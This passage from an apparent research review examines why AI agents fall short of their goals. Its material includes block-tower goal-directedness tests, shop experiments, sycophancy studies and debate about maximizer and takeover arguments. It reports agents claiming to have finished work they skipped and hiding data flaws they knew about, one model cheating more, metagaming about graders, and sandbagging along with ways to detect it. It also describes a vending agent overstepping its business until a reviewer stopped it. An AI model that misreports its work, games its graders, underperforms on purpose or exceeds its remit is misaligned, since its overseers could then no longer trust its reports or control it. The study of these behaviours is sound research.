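Neither possibility looks much like laziness, since Astra worked through the whole product. Opus 4.5 left the hard parts of its tasks undone, while Astra did a great deal of work on an easier version of its task. A maximizer trying to minimize the number of insecure features could have done the same, because a feature that is switched off can't be attacked. Greater persistence therefore wouldn't have helped Sansbury. The agent needed a fuller statement of the goal or better judgment about what its owner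 wanted. A test that the game still worked would also have caught the problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. One would expect such reasoning if training had taught a model to pay attention to its grader, though nothing links it to the Spawn incident. OpenAI also cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish the model's reliability in other settings.

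With four months left, the more modest part of Greenblatt's forecast looks likely to come true, at least for early stopping. Users' complaints about the best models have shifted from giving up to going too far. The prediction that the whole problem would almost disappear looks doubtful, because Mythos 5 was still skipping easy checks in June. But the evidence comes mostly from company tests and individual users, and the forecast is about tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Checking it properly would mean giving the latest models research projects as hard for them as the reversal curse project was for Opus 4.5, then comparing their reports with the work they had done.

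## A block-building test of whether models use the ability they have

Greenblatt's restarts showed that his coding agents could have done more, but not how much more. In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the gap between what eight models did and what they could have done in a simulated world of toy blocks. They estimated what each model could achieve with full use of its abilities by testing it separately on each skill that a task required.

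### The formula

The score for goal-directedness is

(actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result).

All three results are averages over many attempts. The random result is what an agent gets by choosing its actions at random. The full-ability result is the best that an agent with the model's measured abilities could achieve.

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, so two blocks chosen at random come to 15.0 cm on average. With four blocks to choose from, the tallest two come to 17.0 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to find the tallest two every time, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is

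(16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6.

The model has achieved 60 percent of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow. Another model might measure so badly that it could average at most 16.0 cm. If it reaches that average, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter than the first model's. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its ability.

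The gap between chance and perfect performance is narrow, so small differences in height change the score a lot. An extra 0.2 cm adds 0.1 to the score with four blocks and 0.16 with three, where the gap is only 1.25 cm.

### Four tasks with blocks

The models worked entirely in text, typing commands to measure, pick up or stack a block. They could reason in writing before each command.

The tallest-tower task tests information gathering, so the model doesn't know the blocks' heights. Measurements vary randomly around the true height, and about two-thirds fall within 10 percent of it. The researchers told the models that readings were noisy, that repeating them would help, and that they could take as many as they liked. Averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so taking more readings quickly lowers the chance of judging an 8.0 cm block to be taller than an 8.6 cm one.

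| Readings of each block | Chance of picking the shorter block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 20 | 1% |

A second task tests mental effort. The model receives the exact heights of the blocks and only has to name the way to divide them all into two towers that makes the shorter tower as tall as possible. Three blocks allow 3 arrangements, four allow 7 and five allow 15, so a model can find the answer by checking each one. In one run the blocks were 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm tall. The best answer is to leave the tallest block by itself, and Gemini 2.0 Flash found it by going through the possibilities.

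In the third task, the model also has to build the towers. One time in five, the software replaces the model's command with a random one, and one time in five it adds a Wikipedia passage to its own reply. One agent correctly planned to leave block a alone and put b and c together, but then stacked a on c. After an irrelevant passage about language models, it announced that its task was complete. Its shorter tower was 5.1 cm tall, although 8.9 cm was possible.

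The fourth task combines everything. The model must measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it despite the interference.

### Simulating full use of a model's ability

To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers gave it a smaller task, which was only to estimate the height of one block. They recorded its errors and used them to simulate the tallest-tower task. The simulation takes a set of real block heights, adds a random error from the model's record to each, and picks the two blocks that then seem tallest. The true heights of those two blocks determine the result.

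For example, suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.5, 7.0 and 6.0 cm tall, and the errors make them look like 8.2, 8.6, 8.4 and 6.1 cm. The simulated agent picks the second and third blocks and gets a tower of 15.5 cm instead of 17.5 cm. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the full-ability result. This result allows for mistakes the model can't avoid, provided the model measures as carefully in the large task as it did in the small one.

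The two-tower tasks need more tests of ability. The researchers asked each model to list as many arrangements as it could, calculate the height of a given tower, choose the best arrangement from a list, and build a specified arrangement. The simulation then combines each model's errors on all the skills the task requires.

### Fewer measurements in larger tasks

Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models, none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and the shortfall was clearest in the tasks that required measuring.

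Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but added, "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built poor towers. This is unusually clear evidence of weak goal pursuit, because measurements were unlimited and the model had written that it should probably take more.

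Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. They seemed to fall slightly short of their ability in the tasks that involved measuring, but the margin was too small to be certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that gave away tungsten cubes in Anthropic's shop. In the block-building test, where it had no customers to please, it used nearly all of its measured ability. This fits the view that many of its discounts came from accommodation rather than a general lack of effort, though stacking blocks is also much simpler than running a shop.

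The scores depended on how a model's performance compared with its ability, not on performance alone. In the third task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but scored very high, because they built about as well as they had when building was their only job. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had built almost perfectly under that condition but did no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a trait of the model, though eight models and one kind of environment are limited evidence for that conclusion.

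### When the tower falls

A separate test measured persistence more directly. The model had to stack 15 blocks, but at some point the tower fell. The software reported strong winds as the cause and let the model stop or start over.

In one example, a version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks, wrote that building "may not be feasible at this time", and stopped. It had used 9 of its 100 allowed steps, and a complete tower takes 28. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, wrote that it was determined to finish, and built the full 15-block tower on its second attempt. Apart from the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order here as they did by goal-directedness score.

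Giving up here is less clearly a fault than taking only one measurement. The message about strong winds suggests that a second tower might also fall, and the researchers offered the option to stop. But trying again would have taken almost no effort, and one more attempt would have shown whether the wind was still a problem.

The newer *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) includes a similar test, in which an agent's actions fail at random 15 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 eventually repeated a failed action in 58.6 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 59.4 percent, while the small model GPT-OSS-20B never retried immediately. When the tools' behavior could also change, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 43.6 percent, apparently because it had more trouble telling a random failure from a lasting change. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a persistent memory under the same conditions raised its rate from 59.8 to 75.6 percent.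 An agent's retry rate therefore depends partly on whether it can work out what went wrong, so a low rate doesn't always mean it lacks persistence.

### "Really go for it"

If models hold back part of their ability, encouragement might improve their results. Everitt and colleagues added "Really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions in the tallest-tower task, and in another version told it that nothing really mattered, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, though, the model performed far below what its measured ability allowed.

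In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested ten such messages on five models of about the same age, using more than 1,300 varied tasks. Some messages promised a $1,000 reward, threatened a punishment or appealed to a higher purpose. Others called the task meaningless or the model's effort futile. Another language model graded the answers. The discouraging messages reliably reduced effort and quality, while the encouraging ones had mixed effects, depending on the model and message. When encouragement helped, it increased effort more than quality.

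The drop after a discouraging message may reflect instruction-following rather than weak pursuit, since a user who says the answer doesn't matter is arguably giving permission to do less. The mixed results of encouragement are more informative, and they resemble the effect of similar instructions in Microsoft's bargaining test. General encouragement doesn't specify what a model should do differently. An instruction to measure every block ten times would, but Everitt and colleagues don't report trying one.

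### Is combining skills an ability too?

The formula treats any gap between the separate skills and the whole task as a lack of goal-directedness. But a model may be able to measure, plan and build without being able to keep track of all three at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, reports that agents that get most individual steps right often fail the whole task. If combining skills is a separate ability, the full-ability result is too high, which makes the goal-directedness score too low.

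Everitt and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this explanation. In their records, the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, although in the two-tower tasks the researchers had to point out that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. They also led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way, so long conversations were not the main problem. But a model led through the steps doesn't have to organize them itself, and neither did the agents in BABA-Bench that were given lists of steps.

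The drop in measurements is harder to explain as an inability to combine skills, because taking a second reading only requires the model to repeat a command it has just used. But researchers disagree about how to describe a model that knows what to do and doesn't do it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studies this "knowing-doing gap" in games where a model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It checks separately whether the model correctly works out which option is best to try next and whether it then picks that option. The paper describes models that fail the second check as "incapable" of acting on their knowledge, while Everitt and colleagues would count much the same behavior as an unwillingness to use an ability.

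The score can also be too high, because the measure of ability already includes some early stopping. A model can take unlimited readings when its only task is to measure a block, but in the published examples Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after five. Taking twenty readings would have halved the typical error left after five. A score of 1 therefore means only that a model used as much of its ability in the large task as in the small one. This strengthens the main finding, since the models fell short even of a lenient standard.

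The models may also have been serving other goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any test depends on how the tester defines the goal. A mouse heading toward cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, a model that measures each block once does badly if the goal is to build the tallest possible tower, but well if the goal is to build a fairly tall one quickly.

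Rajcic and Søgaard grant that taking ability into account could avoid some other difficulties. In one of their examples, a stone "wants" cheese. Since a stone can't move, its best possible behavior is the same as its random behavior, and a test that only compares it with the best possible behavior can't show that it has no interest in cheese. In the block formula, the stone's full-ability and random results would be equal, so the denominator would be zero and the stone would have no score, which seems right. The problem of defining the goal remains, but it is smaller for the blocks than for Anthropic's shop, because the block researchers asked for a "maximally high" tower, while the shop's goal was just a profitable business.

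### Looking inside a model that takes wrong turns

An agent can also fail because it misunderstands its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect such misunderstandings by examining a model's internal activity. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it acts. The model received the whole map as text and had to navigate to a goal on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. It always made an optimal move on open grids, but only 66.6 percent of the time on the most maze-like ones.

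The researchers then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the numbers the model computes internally. The probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was much less accurate about the walls. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

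That conclusion calls for caution. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match a faulty map by chance. The reconstructed map also explained the model's moves overall less well than the true map did, which suggests that some of the reconstruction's errors came from the probe rather than the model. The researchers could change the model's choices by directly altering its internal activity, but only when they altered every layer of the network at once, so they haven't shown that the model uses the information the probe finds.

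In the same experiments, the model was also distracted in a way that a lack of ability doesn't explain. When a grid contained a key but no locked door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward it. When a key was needed, the model succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. If so, the model was briefly pursuing something other than its stated goal, although it still reached that goal in 98.9 percent of the runs with a useless key.

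When the researchers hid part of the grid, even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly and walked toward known dead ends. Its reasoning focused on the next move and ignored earlier ones. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this happened because its training on mathematics and programming had not prepared it for exploring mazes, rather than because it was pursuing the goal less strongly.

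### Newer models

Everitt and colleagues left out early-2025 reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The eight models they tested are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Two recent studies measure something similar.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four newer models order stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six kinds of hidden trouble could arise, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and the model had to explain its thinking with each weekly order. The skill score resembles the formula for the blocks. It is 0 for a simple rule that ignores all signs of trouble and 1 for a statistical program that sees the same information as the model. In one run, costs were $9,101 with the rule, $6,932 with the program and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the rule,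 Sonnet saved $562 and the program saved $2,169, so Sonnet's score was about 0.26.

Each of the four models noticed 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually within a week. But their average scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last two would have saved money by following the simple rule. The score can't show whether a model used all of its ability, because it compares the model with a program that knows the simulation's exact probabilities, not with the model's own performance on smaller tasks.

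The models sometimes did too little about a disruption and sometimes too much. In the $8,539 run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks but declined to order more because 104 units were on their way, even though it had recognized that the port they had to pass through was congested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with air freight and large extra orders, and kept paying for them after the canal reopened.

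Skipping inspections was often reasonable for GPT-5.4, although its record looks more like weak pursuit at first. It never ordered an inspection in 63 percent of the runs in which many goods were defective, even though it mentioned the defects in its explanations. But an inspection costs $40, and reworking a defective unit costs $15. Even at the simulation's highest defect rate of 6 percent, an inspection saves more in rework than it costs only if a batch has more than about 44 units, which is over two weeks of normal demand. The exception is when the importer was also about to run out of stock.

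One test suggests that models now fall short less often at simple information gathering. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) gave models 60 short puzzles in which they could read two or three records and then travel back in time to change an event. When reading was free and harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna played almost perfectly, with mistakes that reduced their chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points. Reading three records is less tedious than measuring five blocks twenty times each, so these models might still cut corners on a longer job.

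The same models did worse in a version of the puzzles where the agent could no longer change anything it had read, so some records were better left unread. Haiku read such a record in 28 percent of runs, Luna in 39 percent and Sonnet in 56 percent. They understood the rule, since after a harmful reading they almost always gave up on the blocked change or said that it would fail. When Zhang placed a one-sentence reminder under every record, without indicating which ones were harmful, the rates fell to 3, 6 and 1 percent. The models were able to avoid harmful records but often didn't, so here they gathered too much information instead of too little. They also tended to write less before opening a harmful record than before avoiding one, possibly because they hadn't thought for long enough, though Zhang didn't control how much they wrote.

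## What the cases share and where they differ

Agents gave discounts to anyone who asked, bought the first adequate laptop, closed patients' cases before the work was finished, and measured blocks once when they could have measured them twenty times. The table compares the main cases on the points that matter most for explaining them.

| Case | Goal given to the agent | Who could press it to yield | Was success easy to check? | Was more effort cheap? | What reduced the problem |
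|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | "Generate profits" with popular products | Customers | Yes, from the accounts | Yes | Price checks, better prompts and newer models, within a few months |
| Happy Hour machine | Make a profit | Customers | Yes | Yes | A question about whether the offer made financial sense |
| Luna's store | Open a store and make a profit | Employees | Yes, from sales and shift records | Yes | Prompting from Andon's staff to look up its own rules |
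| Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench | Maximize the bank balance | Wholesalers | Yes | Yes | A lower reasoning setting, in part |
| Large shopping site | Buy the best product | Nobody, though the site promoted other products | Only by comparing many products | Fairly | A written request and a checking tool |
| Price bargaining | Get the best deal | The seller | No, the seller's limit was secret | Yes | Training in bargaining, for one small model |
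| BABA-Bench | Complete the patient's case | Hardly anyone | No, the agent never saw the list of outcomes | Yes | A verified list of steps |
| Greenblatt's projects | Complete the task thoroughly | Nobody | No | Often | Checklists, reviewers and restarts |
| Block towers | Build the tallest tower | Nobody | Only by measuring repeatedly | Yes, measurements were unlimited | Guidance through each step |

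Agents mostly made concessions when somebody could press them. They mostly stopped too soon when working without that pressure, on tasks where they couldn't easily tell whether they had succeeded. Nearly all the remedies gave the agent a specific fact, a next step or a test to pass. General appeals to try harder helped less. In the bargaining test, for example, telling the agent to push for the best outcome made little difference. But people tend to publish the remedies that worked, and nine cases can only suggest explanations.

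### Lack of skill or information

If an agent does badly because it lacks a skill or a fact, supplying what is missing should solve the problem, pressure should have little effect, and the mistakes shouldn't consistently favor one party. Mona's order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove fits this description, since nobody had asked for the eggs.

Among the cases in the table, BABA-Bench best fits the explanation that agents fall short because they can't work out the necessary steps. Two models completed nearly all of their runs when given a verified list of steps. Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the action limit by what remained to be done. In 330, the agent only had to find information or obtain a document; in 146, it only had to take actions such as placing an order; and in 358, it had to do both. Agents therefore left gaps in their information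 more often than they failed to act on complete information. The brief for the patient with the broken walker included the instruction "Do not stop at finding equipment or starting a request." Every run of that case still fell short, as one would expect if the agents couldn't work out the steps.

However, having the information was often not enough. Agents could read a guide on when they needed a patient's consent. In runs where they had read it, they still acted without a required permission 29 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent where they hadn't.

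Greenblatt's projects are the clearest evidence against this explanation. In his Redwood Research essay, he describes agents that built questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether the data had any issues, it identified the flaw immediately.

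### Training to please the person present

An agent trained to please should concede to whoever is talking to it, and its mistakes should favor that person. The shop cases fit this prediction best, especially the Happy Hour machine, which sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000 because a customer told it to. Training to please does little to explain the block towers, where there was nobody to please, or why a customer who offered $100 for Irn-Bru never got it.

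In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models give up correct answers when a user objects. They compared 13 saved versions of models from five families, including base models, which have had only pretraining. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers grouped the answers by how strongly the model had preferred them. With few exceptions, the base models abandoned at most a fifth of the answers in any group. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their least strongly preferred answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their most strongly preferred ones.

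When the user named a different answer, several assistants gave up answers they were confident in almost as often as answers they were unsure of. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would change its answer less often when it was more certain. A similar test could help show why Claudius gave discounts, since it may have been accommodating customers or may have believed their stories. Researchers could vary how certain the agent was that a customer's story was false and see whether it gave fewer discounts as its certainty rose.

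Training on human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues instead that preference training strengthens it.

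The form of the pressure also matters. In one test, the user rebutted the model's answer up to four times, with increasing force and with reasons and citations, and the base models abandoned correct answers more often than the fine-tuned ones. Anthropic's explanation that training for helpfulness made Claudius generous is plausible, but the evidence comes from small models answering questions and doesn't identify one training stage as the cause.

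Pleasing people may also matter in Greenblatt's projects. His agents made excuses to AI reviewers but were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something should be done. But this doesn't explain why they skipped the work in the first place.

### Training that rewards work that looks finished

If graders in training reward whatever looks complete, an agent can be expected to skip the parts whose absence is hard to notice and confidently report success, even when nobody is pressuring it. Greenblatt's agents did this. In a related study by Laksh Advani, cited by Vasudevan and colleagues, false success accounted for 45 to 48 percent of failures on one benchmark of conversations with a simulated user when only the agent could change the shared environment, but 3 percent when the user could change it too. A user who takes part in the work can more easily discover that it isn't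 done, though the two kinds of task may differ in other ways.

The closest experiment on the training itself is *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), in which Yue and Vance trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" always scored half a point. Answering therefore gave a higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

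The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model could answer correctly. When the grader accepted all 12 answers, the trained model refused to answer 5 percent of new questions about former states whose capitals it had known. When the researchers changed only those 12 verdicts to rejections, it refused 90 percent. The model still knew the capitals. In a similar experiment with an AI judge as the grader, when the researchers prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

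A few bad grades for one kind of work can therefore teach a model to stop using an ability it still has. A grader that favored long answers also led the model to give longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. By the same mechanism, graders that often reject attempts at hard-to-check work and reward long lists of achievements could produce agents like Greenblatt's. But Yue and Vance didn't train agents on long tasks or reward false claims of completion. Their models learned to hold back answers and say they didn't know, whereas Greenblatt's agents overstated what they had done.

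The block-tower results may also fit this pattern, since even the two most goal-directed models skimped on measuring but not on building. Everitt and colleagues suggest that models may become less impatient near the end of a task. Another reason may also be that a skipped measurement, unlike a badly built tower, isn't visible in the result.

BABA-Bench partly counts against this explanation, because many closing summaries mentioned unfinished work, which an agent trying to look finished would leave out. The shop cases also fit the explanation poorly, because a sale below cost shows up in the accounts.

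### Limits of memory and context

Forgetting should cause more trouble as a task gets longer, and restoring the lost fact should help. Luna's forgotten handbook is the best example. Opus 4.8 is another example, if Andon is right that heavier reasoning made it lose its memory of the business.

The block-tower results are evidence against this explanation, because the tasks were short and Everitt and colleagues found that text length didn't account for the drop in performance. The running case file in BABA-Bench makes forgetting an unlikely cause there too. Yao and colleagues saw assistants give up correct answers after a single objection, so a model can give in even when its context window isn't crowded.

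An agent can also stop early out of a learned habit, as Sonnet 4.5 did with its "context anxiety". A larger context window would help such an agent only if it were told about the extra space.

### Deliberate underperformance

An agent could also do badly on purpose because it expects to gain from a poor result, for example by hiding an ability that would lead its developers to restrict or retrain it. AI safety researchers call this sandbagging. None of the cases is good evidence of it. Greenblatt doubts that his agents intended any sabotage, and they usually admitted omissions as soon as he asked, which a saboteur would have reason to avoid. In his Redwood Research essay, he also argues that an AI with hidden long-term aims would have reason to make its everyday work look as good as possible. He had heard that an earlier Anthropic model invented bad reasons for dismissing safety research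 it seemed to dislike, but he didn't see this in one quick test of newer models.

Sandbagging and ordinary slackness both involve unused ability, so evidence that an agent has an ability and isn't using it can't distinguish them. Evidence that the agent holds back only on certain topics isn't enough either. The models trained by Yue and Vance refused to name capitals they knew, but only those of former states. The 12 changed verdicts in their training were enough to cause this, though someone who hadn't seen the training might have suspected a motive.

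Results worse than chance would be more telling. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets about 25 right. The probability of getting 10 or fewer right by guessing is less than one in a thousand, so an agent with such a score probably recognizes the right answers and avoids them. The formula that Everitt and colleagues use would give this agent a negative value, which they call "anti-goal-directedness". Researchers would still have to rule out misunderstandings, such as the agent thinking it was supposed to pick wrong answers.

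Researchers could also tell an agent in half of the runs that a high score will lead to retraining, and in the other half that a low score will, while keeping everything else the same. An agent that is only slack should do about equally well in both. An agent that wants to avoid retraining and believes what it is told should do worse when high scores lead to retraining. Finding no difference would prove little, however, since a capable agent might suspect the test.

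### Hard work for the wrong person

These explanations fit different cases because the cases are different phenomena. An agent that gives away a shop's profits may be working very hard. In a case Andon Labs describes, a vending machine agent took on a task far outside its business because a customer wanted it to. The customer pretended to have $1 million to spend and asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposing a licensing partnership, but a person reviewing its emails stopped the message.

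By contrast, Greenblatt's agents skipped the difficult parts of a project, which helped neither Greenblatt nor any customer or colleague. Telling such an agent to be less accommodating would not help, and the vending machine agent might have written more letters to universities if it had been told to work harder.

Few of the agents resemble a satisficer, which accepts any result that meets a set threshold. The closest is GPT-5.6 Sol on the large shopping site, which settled for an adequate product from the first page of results. GPT-4o mini may also come close, since it seemed to settle for staying solvent in Vending-Bench. The Happy Hour agent, which agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1, had no visible threshold.

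The agents that left required work undone don't fit the description well either. If a user asks for a program with 20 features, a satisficer that adopts the request as its threshold accepts the first version that has all 20. An agent that stops at 10 might have a lower threshold of its own, such as half the request, or it might stop after a certain amount of work. Asking for only 10 features would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent with a threshold of half would stop at five, while one that stops after a certain amount of work would finish all 10.

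### Changes made together

Most of the real cases can't show which remedy worked, because several things changed at once, as they did between the two phases of Anthropic's Project Vend. Greenblatt's comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 has a similar problem. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete but cheated more. It also had a larger context window, and Greenblatt started giving his agents different work around the time it came out.

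Changes can also depend on each other. Suppose a shop has the following weekly profits (the figures are invented).

| | No price check | Required price check |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | −$100 | −$80 |
| Newer model | −$60 | $100 |

An owner who adds the price check and switches to the newer model at the same time sees profits rise by $200. In the old shop, the price check alone adds $20 and the newer model alone adds $40, so separately they seem to explain only $60 of the rise. The other $140 comes from combining them, perhaps because only the newer model makes good use of the prices it looks up. Once both changes are in place, removing the price check costs $160 and going back to the older model costs $180. The owner therefore needs to measure each change from both starting points.

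Some of the benchmarks come closer to a controlled comparison. Vasudevan and colleagues changed one setting at a time, such as the amount of reasoning. On the shopping site, researchers tested the checking tool separately from written advice.

### An experiment that varies one thing at a time

A simulated version of Anthropic's shop would make a good test. Researchers could vary the model (older or newer), the instruction (the office instruction or an order to maximize profit) and the scaffold (with or without a required price check). The eight combinations would include pairs that differ in only one respect. Every agent would get the same requests from the same customers. Some requests should be justified, such as a refund for an order that never arrived, so that an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything.

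The researchers would record profits, the share of unjustified requests the agent granted, and whether its reports were accurate. They would also need to measure ability separately, as in the block tests. For example, they could ask each model to advise another shopkeeper on the same request. A model that advises refusing a discount but grants it in its own shop is evidently able to judge the request correctly.

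With 100 runs of each combination, 400 runs with the price check could be compared with 400 without it. If the outcome is whether the agent grants a particular discount, and it does so in about half the runs, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about 7 percentage points. The margin for estimating how much the price check's effect depends on the model is about 14 points. Both margins may be wider if runs with the same customers tend to have similar outcomes.

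Four further versions would help separate the explanations, each changing one more thing:

- Giving the agent the cost of each item before it replies should help if it lacks information.
- Replacing customers who plead with customers who silently decline to buy should reduce concessions if the agent wants to please.
- Putting its own discount policy back into its context window before each reply should help if it forgets.
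- Telling it that someone will check only half of its orders, while secretly checking all of them, should reveal whether it works less carefully on the rest.

None of this would show directly what training did. To learn that, researchers would have to run the shop with versions of one model saved at different stages of training, just as Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues put their questions to such versions. The open models in those studies are small and might run the shop badly at every stage, so a company with saved versions of a larger model could test this better.

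## What weak pursuit shows about the maximizer picture

An agent that gives away its stock or measures a block once doesn't look much like an AI that turns the planet into paperclips. Some people take such agents as evidence against the maximizer picture, the view that a capable AI will be a maximizer. Their argument has four steps:

1. If an agent's goal works as a quantity to maximize, the agent will press on for more whenever more is available.
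2. Agents with instructions to make a profit passed up profit that was easy to get.
3. So these agents' goals don't work as quantities to maximize.
4. Developers will build more capable AI in much the same way, so its goals won't work like that either.

Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks, which is good evidence that agents pass up easy profit. The argument from such cases against the maximizer picture is still open to attack because it assumes that the agent was skilled enough to pursue its goal further, that its real goal was the one in its instructions, and that future AI will resemble today's.

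### Many motives instead of one goal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known case against the maximizer picture in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. As he describes their argument, pessimists about AI say that a model learns in training to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. They argue that because gaining power helps with all of these goals, the model develops a general tendency to seek power and carries it into the real world.

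Amodei calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people have mistaken for proof. He says its most important hidden assumption is that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing in its pretraining data. Later training mostly selects among these personas and doesn't give the model a wholly new goal. It can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve. For example, a model that has learned how a decent shopkeeper behaves doesn't have to work out from the goal of profit alone whether to cheat its customers.

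*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly criticizes stories of AI takeover, which tend to assume an agent whose one overriding goal determines all its intermediate goals. Language models are useful because they adapt to context, and their answers to different prompts may seem to express inconsistent values. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far more lax when dealing with customers than when working with toy blocks.

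Amodei lists laziness and sycophancy, along with deception and blackmail, as evidence that AI systems are hard to control. He expects some of their strange behaviors to be coherent and persistent, and some of those to be destructive. For example, a model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel against people, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. In his essay, weak pursuit is evidence against the picture of AI as a single-minded maximizer, but also a sign that training produces behavior nobody planned.

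### Training that favors the lazy

Another argument is that training selects for laziness. A computational physicist who doubts that AI will destroy humanity expects successful systems to be deceitful, sycophantic and lazy, because these traits are easy ways to score well. In his example, a researcher breeds mice to solve mazes but can measure only how long the cheese takes to disappear. A mouse that squeezes through a gap in the wall beats one that has learned the maze, so the researcher ends up with mice that are good at finding gaps and will find another if he plugs one.

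Developers also pay for every computation, so training favors systems that score well with little computation. A system that puts its effort into planning to conquer the world will do worse in training than one that finishes its task and flatters the user. On this view, lazy AI could do great harm in a government or a laboratory by making bad work look good, but it would have little reason to attempt a takeover, which is difficult and risky.

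This describes Greenblatt's coding agents well. But the mouse in the example takes the fastest route it can find to the cheese, so it isn't lazy about that goal. The same story could illustrate a maximizer whose goal differs from the one its trainer intended. The argument from effort also depends on how hard it is to gain power. A system that could gain power easily would save little effort by not seeking it.

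### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The most careful experiments on the critics' side ask whether models fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that an AI pursuing the wrong goal should make consistent errors, while an AI that is simply a mess should make different errors on each attempt. They split a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

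where bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

Three invented shopkeepers show how the measure works. Each should charge $8 for a mug, and each quotes a price twice.

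| Prices quoted | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $5 and $7 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| $6 and $10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The first shopkeeper might be following a policy of low prices. The last shopkeeper's total error is the same, but no policy would explain her prices.

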